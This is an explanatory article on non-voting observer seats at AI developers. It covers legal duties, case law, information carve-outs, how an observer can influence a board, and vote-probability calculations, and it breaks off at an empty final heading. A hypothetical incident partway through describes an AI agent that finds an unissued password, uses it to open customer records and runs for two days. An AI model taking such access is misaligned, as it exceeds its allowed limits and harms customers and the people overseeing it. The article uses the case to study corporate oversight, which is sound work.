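# Non-voting observer seats on AI developers' boards: what they do, where they fall short, and the case for and against them

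## What is a non-voting board observer?

A non-voting board observer is someone who attends a company's board meetings and reads the board's papers but has no vote and is not a director. Investors in young, privately owned companies have used observer seats for decades to monitor their investments. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began using them to bring AI safety specialists into its boardroom.

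### Boards, directors and fiduciary duty

A board is the group with ultimate authority over a company's management. It hires and can fire the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, such as a merger or a big round of fundraising, and must monitor the company's risks, but it does not run the business day to day. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), a case about two board observers, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit gave a more formal list of a board's functions: choosing senior officers, controlling their pay, delegating administrative authority to them, making high-level policy, deciding on financing and the use of capital, and supervising the welfare of the whole enterprise.

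Each voting member of the board is a director. A director has little power alone, because directors act as a body, by voting, and those who are outvoted must accept the result. Each director individually owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means, roughly, becoming properly informed before deciding. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own and those of whoever arranged the appointment. Many directors owe their seats to a particular investor, but courts from Israel to Delaware, the state where many large American companies have their legal home, insist that these directors owe their loyalty first to the company, as the law professors Packin and Alon-Beck note in *The Impact Observer* (2026).

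The duty comes from trust law, which requires anyone who manages property for somebody else to do so carefully and for that person's benefit. The lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, in *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements*, uses this history to explain why observers don't owe the duty. Directors owe it because they control the company's assets and business on behalf of the shareholders, and observers have no such control.

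### How an observer differs from a director

An observer may well read, listen, ask questions and argue in a meeting as the directors do, but has no vote. Zeberkiewicz advises companies to specify in the written agreement that the observer also does not count towards the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), has no veto over budgets or financing, and takes no part in even an informal "straw poll". He suggests that an investor who wants a veto get it through the company's charter or a separate contract, not through the observer.

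An observer's rights come from a contract, whereas a director of a Delaware company has nearly unlimited access to its information by law. Without a contract, an observer has no legal right to know that a meeting is taking place, see the papers for it or inspect the company's books. The contract also sets out what the company may withhold. Stradley Ronon's *Board Observers* notes that there is little case law or statute on the subject, so an observer's position depends almost entirely on the wording of the agreement.

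Holding an observer seat does not by itself create a fiduciary duty to the company. Directors must therefore keep the board's business confidential as part of their duty of loyalty, but observers must do so only if they have signed an agreement. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's US trade body, publishes model contracts that many investors copy. Gasaway and Winter report in *The Board Observer* that its model clause once required observers to treat what they learned in a "fiduciary manner", and that the association deleted those words in 2020. Companies now tend to rely on an ordinary nondisclosure agreement.

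Observers are also removed differently from directors. Shareholders elect directors and can vote them out with or without cause. An observer normally answers to the investor who appointed them, and that investor can replace them. The agreement that grants the seat may also end it on a fixed date or after a specified event. Neither the shareholders nor the directors choose the observer unless the agreement gives them a say.

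### Liability and the Tibet Pharmaceuticals case

The fifth difference is liability, the subject of the leading court decision. Tibet Pharmaceuticals was a holding company that controlled a Chinese maker of traditional Tibetan medicines. It offered three million shares to the public at $5.50 each, under a registration statement (the disclosure document US law requires for such a sale) that took effect in late 2010. The statement did not mention that the manufacturer had defaulted on a loan from the Chinese government a few months earlier, or that the government had frozen the manufacturer's assets just before Tibet filed its final prospectus. After the sale, the Agricultural Bank of China auctioned off those assets, the Nasdaq exchange halted trading, and the share price collapsed.

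Buyers of the shares sued many people, including Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, whom Tibet had named in the document as non-voting board observers. The investment bank that handled the offering had chosen both. The buyers sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes certain people liable for false or missing statements in a registration statement, even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone. Those people include directors and anyone named as a person "performing similar functions". Tibet had told investors that the observers "may nevertheless significantly influence the outcome" of matters before the board. The trial judge thought this was enough to let a jury decide whether the observers' functions were similar to a director's, reasoning that someone with that much influence arguably had more than a director with a single vote.

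In July 2019 the Third Circuit reversed, by two judges to one. The majority's most basic reason was that Zou and Downs could not vote. It added that their loyalties lay with the investment bank, not Tibet's shareholders. Finally, it said that shareholders would never have a chance to vote them out, because their seats would end automatically once the new investors' combined holding fell below five per cent or the share price stayed at $24 or more for fifteen trading days. The majority compared them to a well-connected investment analyst, who might sway a board through reputation alone but would not be considered a director.

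Judge Cowen answered in dissent that influence is a form of power. He pointed out that the two observers were to receive the same pay as Tibet's independent directors and could turn out to matter more than some of them, since a persuasive observer can change the outcome of a vote and a director can be outvoted.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the majority accepted that the observers' influence might be significant. It reasoned that a chance to persuade "is not a grant of power at all", and it considered only how Tibet had described the role on paper, not what Zou and Downs actually did. *Obasi* is therefore good authority on whether an observer counts as a director under one provision of securities law, but it offers hardly any evidence of how much observers influence boards. Two of the three reasons also depended on the terms of that deal, so only the first would apply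 to an observer with no sponsoring bank and no automatic end date.

Observers still face legal risk despite the ruling. Gasaway and Winter, partners at the law firm Skadden, list several ways an observer can become a defendant. One who trades the company's shares on confidential information may break insider-trading law, and one who misuses that information may be liable for negligence. Delaware judges generally defer to a director's honest and careful business judgement, and a Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, but neither protection extends to observers. Observers also have no automatic claim to indemnity, the company's promise to cover a person's legal costs and damages, so they have to negotiate for it.

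Insurance is also a problem for observers. Companies seldom add them to the policy that covers directors, and in private companies that policy typically excludes disputes between two people it insures. Gasaway and Winter think observers are most likely to get cover from the appointing investor's policy. That works for a venture fund's employee, but an independent expert whom no fund appointed would have to get the same protection from the company or go without.

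An observer can also become so influential that the law stops treating them as an outsider. In English law, a shadow director is someone without the title whose instructions the directors habitually follow, and who therefore bears many of a director's duties and liabilities. Packin and Alon-Beck (2024), in *The Board Whisperers*, warn that a very influential observer could fall into this category in the United Kingdom, whereas American courts may defer more to what the parties have agreed. Delaware's test is whether an outsider actually dominates or controls the board, which Winter, interviewed for OnBoard's *Board Observers*, described as a high bar. Still, for anyone who takes the seat to change a company's behaviour, the legal risk is greatest if the board always follows their word.

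### Where the role comes from

Packin and Alon-Beck trace the observer to "board-visitation" clauses that American venture capitalists began writing into their deals in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s the clause was routine, at least at some firms. Feld (2012), in *Should VC Board Observers Rights Exist?*, recalled that his firm, Mobius Venture Capital, always obtained observer rights on top of a board seat, usually so that a junior colleague could attend with a partner or stand in for an absent one. Levine (2005), in *Board Observer vs. Board Member*, wrote that as an associate at Mobius he could not take board seats, so he attended as an observer and considered himself an active participant.

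Observer seats began partly as a convenience but turned out to solve other problems, mainly liability. An investor can use one to watch a company closely and speak up without the legal burdens of a director. Investors have also hoped that an observer would not count under US competition law, which restricts the same person or firm from holding seats on the boards of two competitors. Foreign investors have used observers to avoid the security reviews that come with control, though the US government has since extended those reviews to some investments that carry observer rights.

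Pension law also gives some venture funds good reason to ask for formal access to a company even when they cannot get a board seat. According to Startup Company Lawyer's *What is a management rights letter* (2007), a fund that manages pension money escapes a strict set of federal rules only if at least half its assets are in companies where it has rights to take part in, or substantially influence, management. Funds often cannot get a board seat, and Gasaway and Winter observe that founders have become more reluctant to give up seats while funding rounds have grown. The lead investor in a round may get a director, and the rest generally have to settle for an observer or a quarterly update.

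In a survey reported in *Board Observers*, 82 per cent of venture investors said they used observers, which is the best figure for how common the practice has become. The National Venture Capital Association ran the survey with Packin and Alon-Beck in the fourth quarter of 2023, although several later accounts date it to January 2024. The sample was 147 chief financial officers of US venture funds. Every fund with more than $500 million under management used observers, and 21 per cent of firms planned to have more of them. Packin and Alon-Beck call their survey samples small and self-selected, and treat the results as a sign of direction. The 82 per cent is also not the proportion of start-ups with an observer, because a fund counted as a user if it had an observer in even one of its companies.

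Publicly traded companies rarely have observers. They must publish regular financial reports, which already contain much of what an investor would want to learn from a board meeting, and dissatisfied shareholders can apply pressure in other ways, such as a public campaign. Observers who learn important unpublished information also cannot lawfully trade on it, and neither can the investors who sent them, a problem that hardly arises in private companies. Winter mentions observers who ask the company to stop giving them board papers during sensitive periods. The exceptions he and Gasaway give among public companies are those emerging from restructuring, those with a commercial partner among their shareholders, and those that kept an observer from before they went public.

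Activist investors, who buy large stakes in order to change how a company is run, are a further exception. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?*, Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala report that a company's share price falls, relative to other activist campaigns, on news that the activist has won the right to appoint an observer. They think investors see the seat as a sign of weak influence. Blomkvist and Redor (2026), in *How do investors react to the appointment of board observers?*, looked at observer appointments in general and found a positive reaction, which was stronger for observers who brought resources or monitoring to the board. The two results may be compatible, because an activist who accepts an observer seat has often failed to get a voting one, while a company that invites in a useful outsider has given nothing up. Both studies measure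 what traders expected of observers, not what observers did.

### From investors to safety experts

Three other roles are easy to confuse with this one. An adviser supplies expertise the company has asked for, whereas an observer usually represents someone else's interest. An auditor examines the company's records and gives a formal opinion on them. A court-appointed monitor checks whether the company is obeying a court order and reports to the judge. Unlike auditors and monitors, an observer is present while the directors are still deliberating.

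That presence makes the role attractive to people who care about something other than a return on investment. In *The Impact Observer*, Packin and Alon-Beck propose giving such a seat to someone whose job is to warn the board when a company drifts from its stated mission or neglects long-term risks. They expect a person with no vote and little liability to ask blunter questions than a director would. Their evidence for this is thin so far. About a dozen lawyers and investors answered one of their questionnaires in June 2025, and most thought that such an observer would notice trouble sooner than the directors, though a few expected "green window-dressing".

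An AI developer can also let a safety expert attend board meetings without a vote. The company gives up little, since control doesn't change hands. The expert may hear of a decision while there is still time to argue about it, and takes on no duty of loyalty to the company by accepting. But the role developed around investors, and an investor's observer represents a fund that can decline to invest in the next round. A safety expert brings no capital, so any influence they have must come from their knowledge, their reputation, and the terms of the agreement they sign.

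## What information does an observer receive, and what can be withheld?

In American venture deals, an observer's agreement usually starts from the National Venture Capital Association's model Investors' Rights Agreement. A company, its investors and its founders use this contract to settle matters such as information rights and observer seats (Nixon Peabody, *NVCA investor rights agreement*). In the current version (NVCA, *Model IRA*, October 2025), the observer clause is in square brackets, which means that the parties can leave it out.

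### The model clause, part by part

The clause begins by letting the investor keep its observer only as long as it owns a minimum number of preferred shares, which the parties fill in. A safety expert owns no shares, so the expert's agreement would need a different condition, such as a fixed term.

While the condition holds, the company must invite the observer to all board meetings. The clause does not mention committees, where boards do much of their detailed work. Gasaway and Winter describe contracts that cover committees as typical, so investors apparently often ask for this. Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts*, which collects wording from signed deals, includes such a clause. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Board Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* also gives the observer "the right to be heard" at board and committee meetings. The model does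 not include this right, so an observer who relies on it may attend but can speak only if the directors allow it.

The company must also give the observer copies of all notices, minutes, consents and other materials it gives the board. The notices matter because an observer who doesn't know about a special meeting can't attend it. A consent is a resolution that the directors sign instead of meeting, so there is no discussion for the observer to join. An optional phrase requires the company to send the copies "promptly following provision to the directors", which allows the observer to receive them after the directors do. If the parties delete the phrase, the clause sets no deadline. Anyone who hopes to object before a vote has reason to negotiate for the papers to arrive when the directors get theirs.

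In return, the observer must agree to keep the information confidential. The "fiduciary manner" wording that the association deleted in July 2020 went further, because someone who promises to act as a fiduciary arguably must also use the information for the company's benefit. That would be awkward for an investor's representative, and more so for a safety expert who came to think that the company's interests and the public's had diverged. According to Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update* (2020), many people had thought the wording misplaced in a clause about observers. Stradley Ronon notes that companies often still ask observers to behave as if they owed fiduciary duties, while investors often want the contract to state that they don't.

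Under a separate section of the model, the investor who appointed the observer may use the company's confidential information only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. The investor may share the information with its lawyers and accountants and, in the ordinary course of business, with its own partners. These terms fit a safety expert badly, because the expert has no investment to monitor and would more likely want to consult another specialist than an accountant. How much the expert could say in public would also depend on the wording.

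The observer's rights end immediately before the company first sells shares to the public, or when it otherwise becomes subject to regular public reporting. The parties can add a sale of the company as a third trigger. The drafters explain that a listed company will have to limit what it tells investors to what it files with the securities regulator. That reason is weaker for an expert who owns no shares, but a developer that copied the clause unchanged would still lose its safety observer when it went public.

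The clause ends with carve-outs that let the company withhold any information, or exclude the observer from any part of a meeting, if access would be "reasonably likely" to damage legal privilege, disclose trade secrets or "highly confidential information", or put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The company may also exclude the observer from a discussion that relates solely to a subject in which the observer or the investor may have a conflict of interest. An optional carve-out covers competitors. The company decides whether these tests are met, and the clause does not require it to give reasons, supply an edited version or tell the observer that it has withheld something. Some companies accept stricter wording. In one of Law Insider's samples, the company must first conclude in good faith, on the advice of outside lawyers, that excluding the observer is reasonably necessary to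 preserve privilege.

### What a director can see

By contrast, section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's books and records "and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders have a much weaker right: they must make a sworn demand, describe what they want and why, and usually accept a fixed list of formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Investors who sign the association's model agreement give up even that right until the company goes public.

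Vice Chancellor Laster's ruling in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) shows how far a director's right to information extends. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, which announced in March 2013 that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked on a financial restructuring without him. When he asked, he was told that no deal was under consideration. He learned of the deal on a Friday, when he was emailed 385 pages of documents for a vote the next day. He was outvoted and sued. The company argued that legal privilege allowed it to withhold its lawyers' advice from him.

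Laster held that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that it covers legal advice, because all the directors are joint clients of the company's lawyers. The majority could not choose which directors received that advice. It also could not refuse Kalisman the advice because he might leak it, since the company could sue a director who broke his duties. Laster recognised three exceptions. A director can agree in advance to receive less, the board can openly set up a committee with its own lawyers, and the company can withhold advice from a director who has clearly become its opponent. The last exception applied to Kalisman only from the day of the vote, so he was entitled to the advice the company had received before then.

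The right can even extend to the investor a director represents. Ira Weiss, a venture capitalist on the board of the futures exchange FairX, opposed a quick sale to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Shareholders removed him the day after he formally asked for documents about the deal. His funds later went to court over the value of their shares, and Laster ruled in *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange* (2023) that the company could not withhold from them the legal advice it had received while Weiss was a director. Laster reasoned that a director who also manages a fund "has only one brain", so the company should have expected the funds to know what Weiss knew. The company could have kept the advice from them with a confidentiality agreement or a separate committee.

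An observer has no claim to information comparable to a director's. In a 2019 dispute over the records of the pizza chain Papa John's, described in Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*, a Delaware court held that a director should generally have access at least equal to that of the rest of the board. According to LexBlog, Chancellor Bouchard of the same court also thought a company should not make a director sign a confidentiality agreement before handing over records. Observers sign such an agreement before they receive any records, and they still receive less information than directors.

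But these rights did not keep Kalisman or Weiss informed at the time. Kalisman got his documents through a lawsuit after the vote. Weiss got a reply that his request was "no longer relevant" because he was no longer a director. A determined management can withhold information from directors as well as observers. But a director who finds out can ask a judge to order disclosure, with the burden on the company. An observer's side can complain only that the company broke a contract, and the contract's exceptions may well permit what the company did.

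### Why an observer's presence can destroy legal privilege

Gasaway and Winter call attorney-client privilege the most common limit on what observers receive. The privilege protects legal advice only if it stays confidential between lawyer and client. If the company lets a third party hear the advice, a court may treat the privilege as waived, and an opponent in a lawsuit can then demand to see the advice. Unlike a director, who is a joint client, an observer counts as a third party.

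In *Finjan v. SonicWall* (2020), Magistrate Judge DeMarchi ruled that a company had waived privilege by sharing legal advice with a board observer. Finjan, a cybersecurity company, had given documents containing its lawyers' advice on its patents to an observer from Cisco, one of its investors, mostly in 2005 and 2006. Years later Finjan sued both Cisco and a third company, SonicWall, for infringing its patents, and SonicWall asked for the documents. Finjan argued that it and Cisco had shared a legal interest in the patents. DeMarchi found that Cisco's only interest was that of a shareholder and that its observer seat created no common legal interest "with or without an obligation of confidentiality", so SonicWall got the advice.

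Other courts might not follow her. Stradley Ronon points to *PharmaNetics v. Aventis*, a 2005 case in which a federal court in North Carolina reached the opposite result, and McGuireWoods' *California Federal Court Takes a Narrow View of the Common Interest Doctrine* (2020) describes the reasoning in *Finjan* as "somewhat counter-intuitive". But a company's lawyers can take little reassurance from the split, because they cannot know in advance which court will hear a future case. They have even less reason for reassurance if the observer is an independent expert. An expert with no stake in the company would find it harder to claim a common interest in the company's legal position than Cisco, which had invested in Finjan.

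A second protection, for "work product" prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit, is harder to lose. Showing the material to an outsider waives the protection only if it enables an opponent to get the material, so a strict confidentiality agreement helps. Finjan could not produce one that Cisco had signed, and it lost this protection too. But DeMarchi's deciding reason was that Finjan had since let both sides use the documents as evidence in its case against Cisco.

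A company can lose privilege over an entire investigation by presenting the findings at one board meeting. In *Ryan v. Gifford*, as McGuireWoods' *Ryan v. Gifford* recounts, a committee of directors had outside lawyers investigate alleged wrongdoing, then shared their report with the full board, including directors who were under investigation and had brought their own lawyers. The Delaware court ruled in 2007 that the company had waived privilege over all communications relating to the investigation, not just the presentation, as Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* explains. A safety observer would not normally be an opponent of the investigation, as the people in that room were, but a cautious lawyer who knows the case will still ask an observer to leave before presenting an investigation. The carve-out only works if somebody uses it, and McGuireWoods' *Court Highlights the Risk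 of Having Outsiders Attend Board of Directors Meetings* warns that clients and lawyers sometimes forget to.

### Why safety incidents fall under the privilege carve-out

A serious incident at an AI developer may lead to lawsuits or questions from regulators, so the company has good reason to put lawyers in charge of the investigation from the first day. Staff then tell the lawyers what happened, and the lawyers write a report that combines the facts with advice on liability. Legal privilege can also cover the work of outside specialists. McGuireWoods (2000) explains that privilege generally covers an accountant whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice, but not one whom the client hires directly. The same reasoning would probably apply to engineers whom the lawyers hire to reconstruct what a model did. The standard clause could then allow the company to withhold the best technical account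 of the incident, even if nobody set out to hide anything from the observer.

Privilege has limits that an observer can use. It protects what the client and the lawyer told each other, but not the underlying facts, and Delaware's rule covers only communications made to help provide legal services. A company can therefore have its engineers write an ordinary incident report, separate from the legal one, and give it to the board and the observer. The observer agreement could require this; otherwise the company decides. In court, whoever claims privilege has to prove it, but a company's lawyer can ask an observer to leave a board meeting without first proving the claim to a judge.

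The rule about accountants also suggests a way around the problem. The company's lawyers could hire the safety expert to help with a particular investigation, and the expert could then probably read the whole file. But the expert would not be independent during that investigation, because they would be working for the company's lawyers and subject to their instructions.

### Trade secrets, conflicts and closed sessions

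At an AI developer, the exception for trade secrets may matter even more than the one for privilege. Trade-secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so companies are careful about who sees it. But the model clause also covers "highly confidential information", which it does not define, and anything whose disclosure could cause competitive harm. A developer could use this wording to withhold its training methods, the abilities of an unreleased model, the results of dangerous-capability tests or the date of the next launch. A safety expert would have most to contribute on these subjects. An agreement written for such an expert could list safety information that the company may not withhold on this ground.

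The conflict-of-interest carve-out is easier to justify. If the board is deciding whether to sue an investor or how to negotiate with it, the investor's observer should not hear the discussion. The word "solely" limits the exclusion to the part of the meeting about that subject, though "may have" means that a possible conflict is enough. A safety expert is less likely to have money at stake but could still have conflicts, for example through paid work for a rival developer or for a government considering action against the company. Having publicly criticized the company is not a conflict in the same sense. If the company could treat it as one, it could exclude the expert from the discussions the seat was meant for.

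Boards also hold closed sessions because directors want to talk freely. The model clause covers all board meetings and lets the company send the observer out only for listed reasons, which do not include this one. But directors can easily avoid the clause by telephoning each other, which is not a meeting, or by referring the matter to a committee that the clause does not cover. The Morgans directors used a committee to exclude even Kalisman, a colleague with full legal rights. On the day of the vote, they created a subcommittee of every member of an existing committee except him.

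### An illustration: one incident under three agreements

In a hypothetical incident, a developer is testing a new AI agent on its own systems. The agent finds a password that nobody gave it, uses it to open customer records, and runs for two days before an engineer stops it. Two weeks earlier, another engineer had warned a manager that the agent had too much access. Management reports in one slide of the board papers that the company contained the incident, found no harm to customers and is improving its controls. An outside law firm writes a report for the board that includes the earlier warning. The directors then hold a closed discussion with the lawyers about liability and whether to delay the product.

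| | Standard clause | Clause with no carve-outs | Standard clause plus access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's slide | Yes, unless the company treats it as highly confidential | Yes | Yes, with the same exception |
| Lawyers' report | No | Yes, but the company may lose privilege | No |
| Closed discussion | No | Yes, with the same risk | No |
| The agent's logs and the earlier warning | No | Only what the report includes | Possibly, if the observer asks the right people |

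Under the standard clause, the observer learns that an incident took place and that management considers it closed. Being asked to leave also suggests to the observer that the matter is more serious than it appears from the slide. An experienced observer would ask, before leaving, how long the agent ran and who knew about the risk, but a director who has read the report may not feel free to answer.

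For this one incident, the clause with no carve-outs is much better for the observer. But the company's lawyers would know about the clause before they started work. They could brief the directors by telephone instead of writing a report, or deliver the report to a committee that the observer cannot attend. The full board and the observer might then both receive less than before.

An observer with access to staff can ask the engineers what the agent did and when the alarm should have sounded. Those facts are not privileged, even if the engineers have also told them to the lawyers. The observer still won't learn what the lawyers advised or how the directors reacted. The inspection clause in the association's model is a rough precedent for this access, since it lets large investors discuss the company's affairs with its officers. However, it doesn't extend to other staff, and the company may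 refuse anything it reasonably considers confidential, a lower threshold than the observer clause's "highly confidential". A safety expert would need to speak to the engineers themselves, preferably without a manager present.

Engineers might also hesitate to talk to an observer. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). A board observer is none of these, so an agreement that promises access to staff should also promise that the company will not punish them for what they tell the observer.

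### What never reaches the board

Even with better carve-outs, an observer normally has a right only to the papers the company provides to the board, and management decides most of what those are. If there had been no slide in the illustration, an observer with the most generous version of the clause could have attended every meeting, read every page and never heard of the incident, and the company would still have kept to the agreement.

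Most of what happens in a company stays below board level. Delaware courts call some of it "Officer-Level Materials", which Mondaq's *An Updated Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands* defines as communications between officers or employees that nobody passed up to the board. In the invented incident, the engineer's warning to the manager is in this category. A director who suspected something could request it under the statutory right to "other corporate records", but that right has limits. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from a 2016 case that directors should ask for what they need and not for "all communications", which might include routine daily exchanges. An observer must first know enough to suspect something, and then persuade a director to make the request.

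The gap between what a company knows and what an observer learns is particularly wide in AI. *The Law of Stop* points out that a developer often learns of its model's capabilities before anyone else and knows the most about them. A summary for directors leaves out most of what a specialist would need to check it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reconstructing an incident may require access to the developer's proprietary systems, and that many developers keep activity logs only briefly or not at all. By the time an observer reads about an incident in a quarterly board paper, the company may have deleted the logs.

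Access to staff narrows the gap. So would a rule requiring management to tell the board and the observer, within a few days, about every incident above a stated level of severity. This would go beyond the association's inspection clause, which expressly exempts the company from creating new material. The threshold is the rule's weak point, because the managers who have to report an incident would usually also decide how severe it was.

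## How can someone without a vote influence a board?

An observer who learns of a problem has to persuade somebody else to act on it. Boards spend little of their time voting, so lacking a vote is less of a handicap than it sounds. According to Kellblog's *The Proper Role of the Board Observer*, written for start-up executives, the vote takes about a minute and the discussion before it takes the other 99 per cent of the meeting. In *Nothing Boring About OpenAI's Board*, Siegler recalls from his own time as a director and as an observer that most votes were on routine matters, such as share grants to staff and the minutes of the last meeting. An observer can try to influence the discussion or put pressure on the company from outside.

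### Asking questions

Management has no legal duty to answer an observer's questions. It answers because the directors are listening, and any of them can insist on a better reply. A question works best when at least one director also wants to know the answer. For example, an observer with safety expertise might ask which test result would make the company delay a launch. If management can't name one, the directors learn something about the launch plan that was not in their board papers.

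The directors' own legal duties give an observer's questions some extra weight. As Packin and Alon-Beck explain, a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996 makes directors liable for a sustained failure to monitor whether the company complies with the law. If the minutes show that an observer asked about a particular danger, directors will struggle to claim later that nobody raised it. But the company writes the minutes and only directors vote on whether they are accurate, so having a vote is of some use even here.

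The chair also decides who speaks. Kellblog says most observers should be "seen and not heard" unless a director asks for their opinion, and mentions chief executives who seat observers along the wall or let them attend only by video. It suggests that observers read the board papers early and send their questions to the chief executive before the meeting. Early questions can change what management presents, but they also give management time to prepare an evasive answer. If the chief executive ignores a question, the directors may never hear it.

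### Supplying expertise

An expert observer is most useful when none of the directors can check what management tells them. Packin and Alon-Beck cite experiments on problem-solving groups in which dissent improved decisions by prompting members to share information the others lacked. The experiments did not involve company boards, where a newcomer may find it harder to get others to listen. Packin and Alon-Beck also think observers will be blunter than directors, partly because courts may demand more of a director who claims special knowledge.

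Theory suggests that expertise can make up for the lack of a vote when a committee's members want roughly the same thing and can talk before they vote. *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions* (Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, 2022) cites a mathematical result by Coughlan that members of such a committee can do best by honestly sharing what they know and then all voting the same way. It then makes no difference who has a vote, as long as everyone can join the discussion.

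By that reasoning, an expert loses little by having no vote when the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The vote matters when the directors accept the expert's facts but want something different, such as to launch before a competitor does, because more expertise is unlikely to change their minds. Expertise may also fail to persuade directors on a factual question if management's own specialists disagree with the observer. Directors who can't judge between them will probably trust the specialists who work with the model every day.

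### Talking to directors between meetings

Directors often form their views before they meet. *Opening the ‘black box’*, a review of research by people who watched boards at work, cites one researcher's remark that much of the talk relevant to decisions happens in corridors, car parks and private offices. Important matters still reach the boardroom, because a decision has no legitimacy until the board makes it there. An observer who first speaks up at the meeting may therefore be arguing with people who have already agreed among themselves.

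In a private conversation, a director can also admit to not understanding a technical paper, or ask for help wording a question that management will find hard to avoid. Kellblog recommends talking to the chief executive after the meeting, which it says is often more effective than speaking too much during it. That suits an investor who wants to help the chief executive, but a safety expert worried about one of the chief executive's own decisions would do better to call an independent director, one with no ties to management or the main investors.

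But the standard observer clause does not give observers a right to these conversations, so they depend on the directors' goodwill. The conversations also leave no record, and a director who ignores a private warning does not have to explain why.

Investors can also influence who becomes a director. Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and Xuan (2019), in *More than Money*, found that venture capitalists recruited managers from their own networks for companies they had backed. They also recruited outside directors, and whether they did so did not depend on having a board seat. The study suggests that an investor who stays off the board may want a trusted acquaintance there instead. A safety expert could recommend candidates too, but has no shares to back the recommendation.

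### Reporting to whoever made the appointment

An investor's observer can say little in meetings and still have influence if the investor can act afterwards. Kellblog advises companies to let lenders' observers speak more freely than most other observers, because a lender may be able to demand its money back and bankrupt the company. Gasaway and Winter think observer seats may be critical for lenders to companies in financial trouble, because these lenders need information more often than monthly or quarterly reports provide it.

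An observer's influence can also come from a government. In 2024 Nano Dimension, an Israeli company, agreed to buy Desktop Metal, an American maker of industrial 3D printers used in missile defence. The US committee that reviews foreign investments drafted a security agreement requiring a non-voting observer, a US citizen who would monitor compliance with export controls and information security. Nano objected that the observer would be loyal to the US government rather than to Nano, and tried to use this to get out of the deal. As Packin and Alon-Beck recount, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in March 2025 that monitoring and reporting did not amount to control, and ordered Nano to complete the purchase. A company will take this kind of observer seriously even without a vote, because it knows the government will read the observer's reports.

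There is some evidence that investors' representatives pass information back to them. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* compares companies before and after an activist investor's nominees joined the board, and finds that leaks of company information rose by 25 to 27 percentage points relative to other companies. The increase came from nominees employed by the activist fund. These nominees were directors, who owe the company a duty of loyalty that observers do not.

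This route fails if the company itself appointed the expert, who then reports to the same people they are supposed to influence. When Packin and Alon-Beck asked 11 lawyers and investors who should nominate an observer for a company's social mission, four chose public-interest bodies such as campaign groups, and only two chose the existing board or management. An observer nominated by a public-interest body would be more independent, but that body can't threaten to call in a loan as a lender can. It would have to rely mainly on publicity, and the observer's confidentiality agreement may prevent it from learning enough to publicize.

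### Resigning in protest

An observer's resignation hurts the company only if the company benefited from the observer's presence. Packin and Alon-Beck say that an observer lets a company show investors and regulators that it is open to scrutiny without giving up control. In their survey, four of the 11 respondents thought the greatest benefit of a mission observer was trust from people outside the company. A respected expert who leaves takes some of that trust away, so the possibility of a resignation may make directors consider a warning they would prefer to ignore.

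For a resignation to put pressure on the board, outsiders have to notice it and understand why the expert left. If the expert can't explain the reason, the company can call the departure routine. The expert can resign only once, loses all access by doing so, and may be replaced by somebody more agreeable. Directors are unlikely to believe that anyone would resign over a test report that arrives two weeks late, even though a long series of such lapses could do as much harm as one reckless launch.

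An observer who hopes to become a director has a further reason to stay, and may not want to seem difficult. *Why large listed companies use board observers* (Löflund, Redor and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of French annual reports from 2010 to 2022 and found that about a quarter of observers later became directors. Boards used the seat partly to try out candidates before committing to them for several years.

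### What the missing vote is worth

Suppose that the observer instead had one of nine votes on a board. Five votes make a majority, so this one decides the matter only if the other eight directors split 4–4. If each of the eight votes yes independently with probability p, the chance of that split is:

70 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴

The 70 is the number of ways to choose which four of the eight directors vote yes. If each director is as likely to vote yes as no (p = 0.5), the chance of a tie is 27 per cent. It falls to 4.6 per cent when p is 0.8 and to less than half of one per cent when p is 0.9. Directors approve most of what management proposes, so one extra vote would very rarely change the result on a typical proposal.

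Persuasion can matter more than a single vote, because a good argument may move several votes at once. The table shows the chance that a nine-member board approves a proposal when one person in the room objects. In the middle column, the objector is an observer and all nine directors vote independently. In the right-hand column, the objector is one of the nine and votes no.

| Each other director's chance of voting yes | Objector has no vote | Objector has one of nine votes |
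|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 94% |
| 60% | 73% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |

If each director starts with an 80 per cent chance of voting yes, an objector who has a vote but convinces nobody lowers the chance of approval by only about four percentage points. An observer could achieve the same with an argument that lowers each director's chance of voting yes to 74 per cent, and would achieve far more by lowering it to 60 per cent.

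But a director can also argue, and their vote matters more as they persuade the others. At 60 per cent, the vote lowers the chance of approval by a further 14 percentage points, because the board is now close to an even split. Persuasive experts therefore lose the most by not having a vote.

A vote also counts for more on a small committee. With three members, one vote is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens 32 per cent of the time if each independently has a 0.8 probability of voting a particular way. If a committee holds the important power, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does over model releases, an observer on the full board may be poorly placed to influence the most valuable votes.

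### What the calculation leaves out

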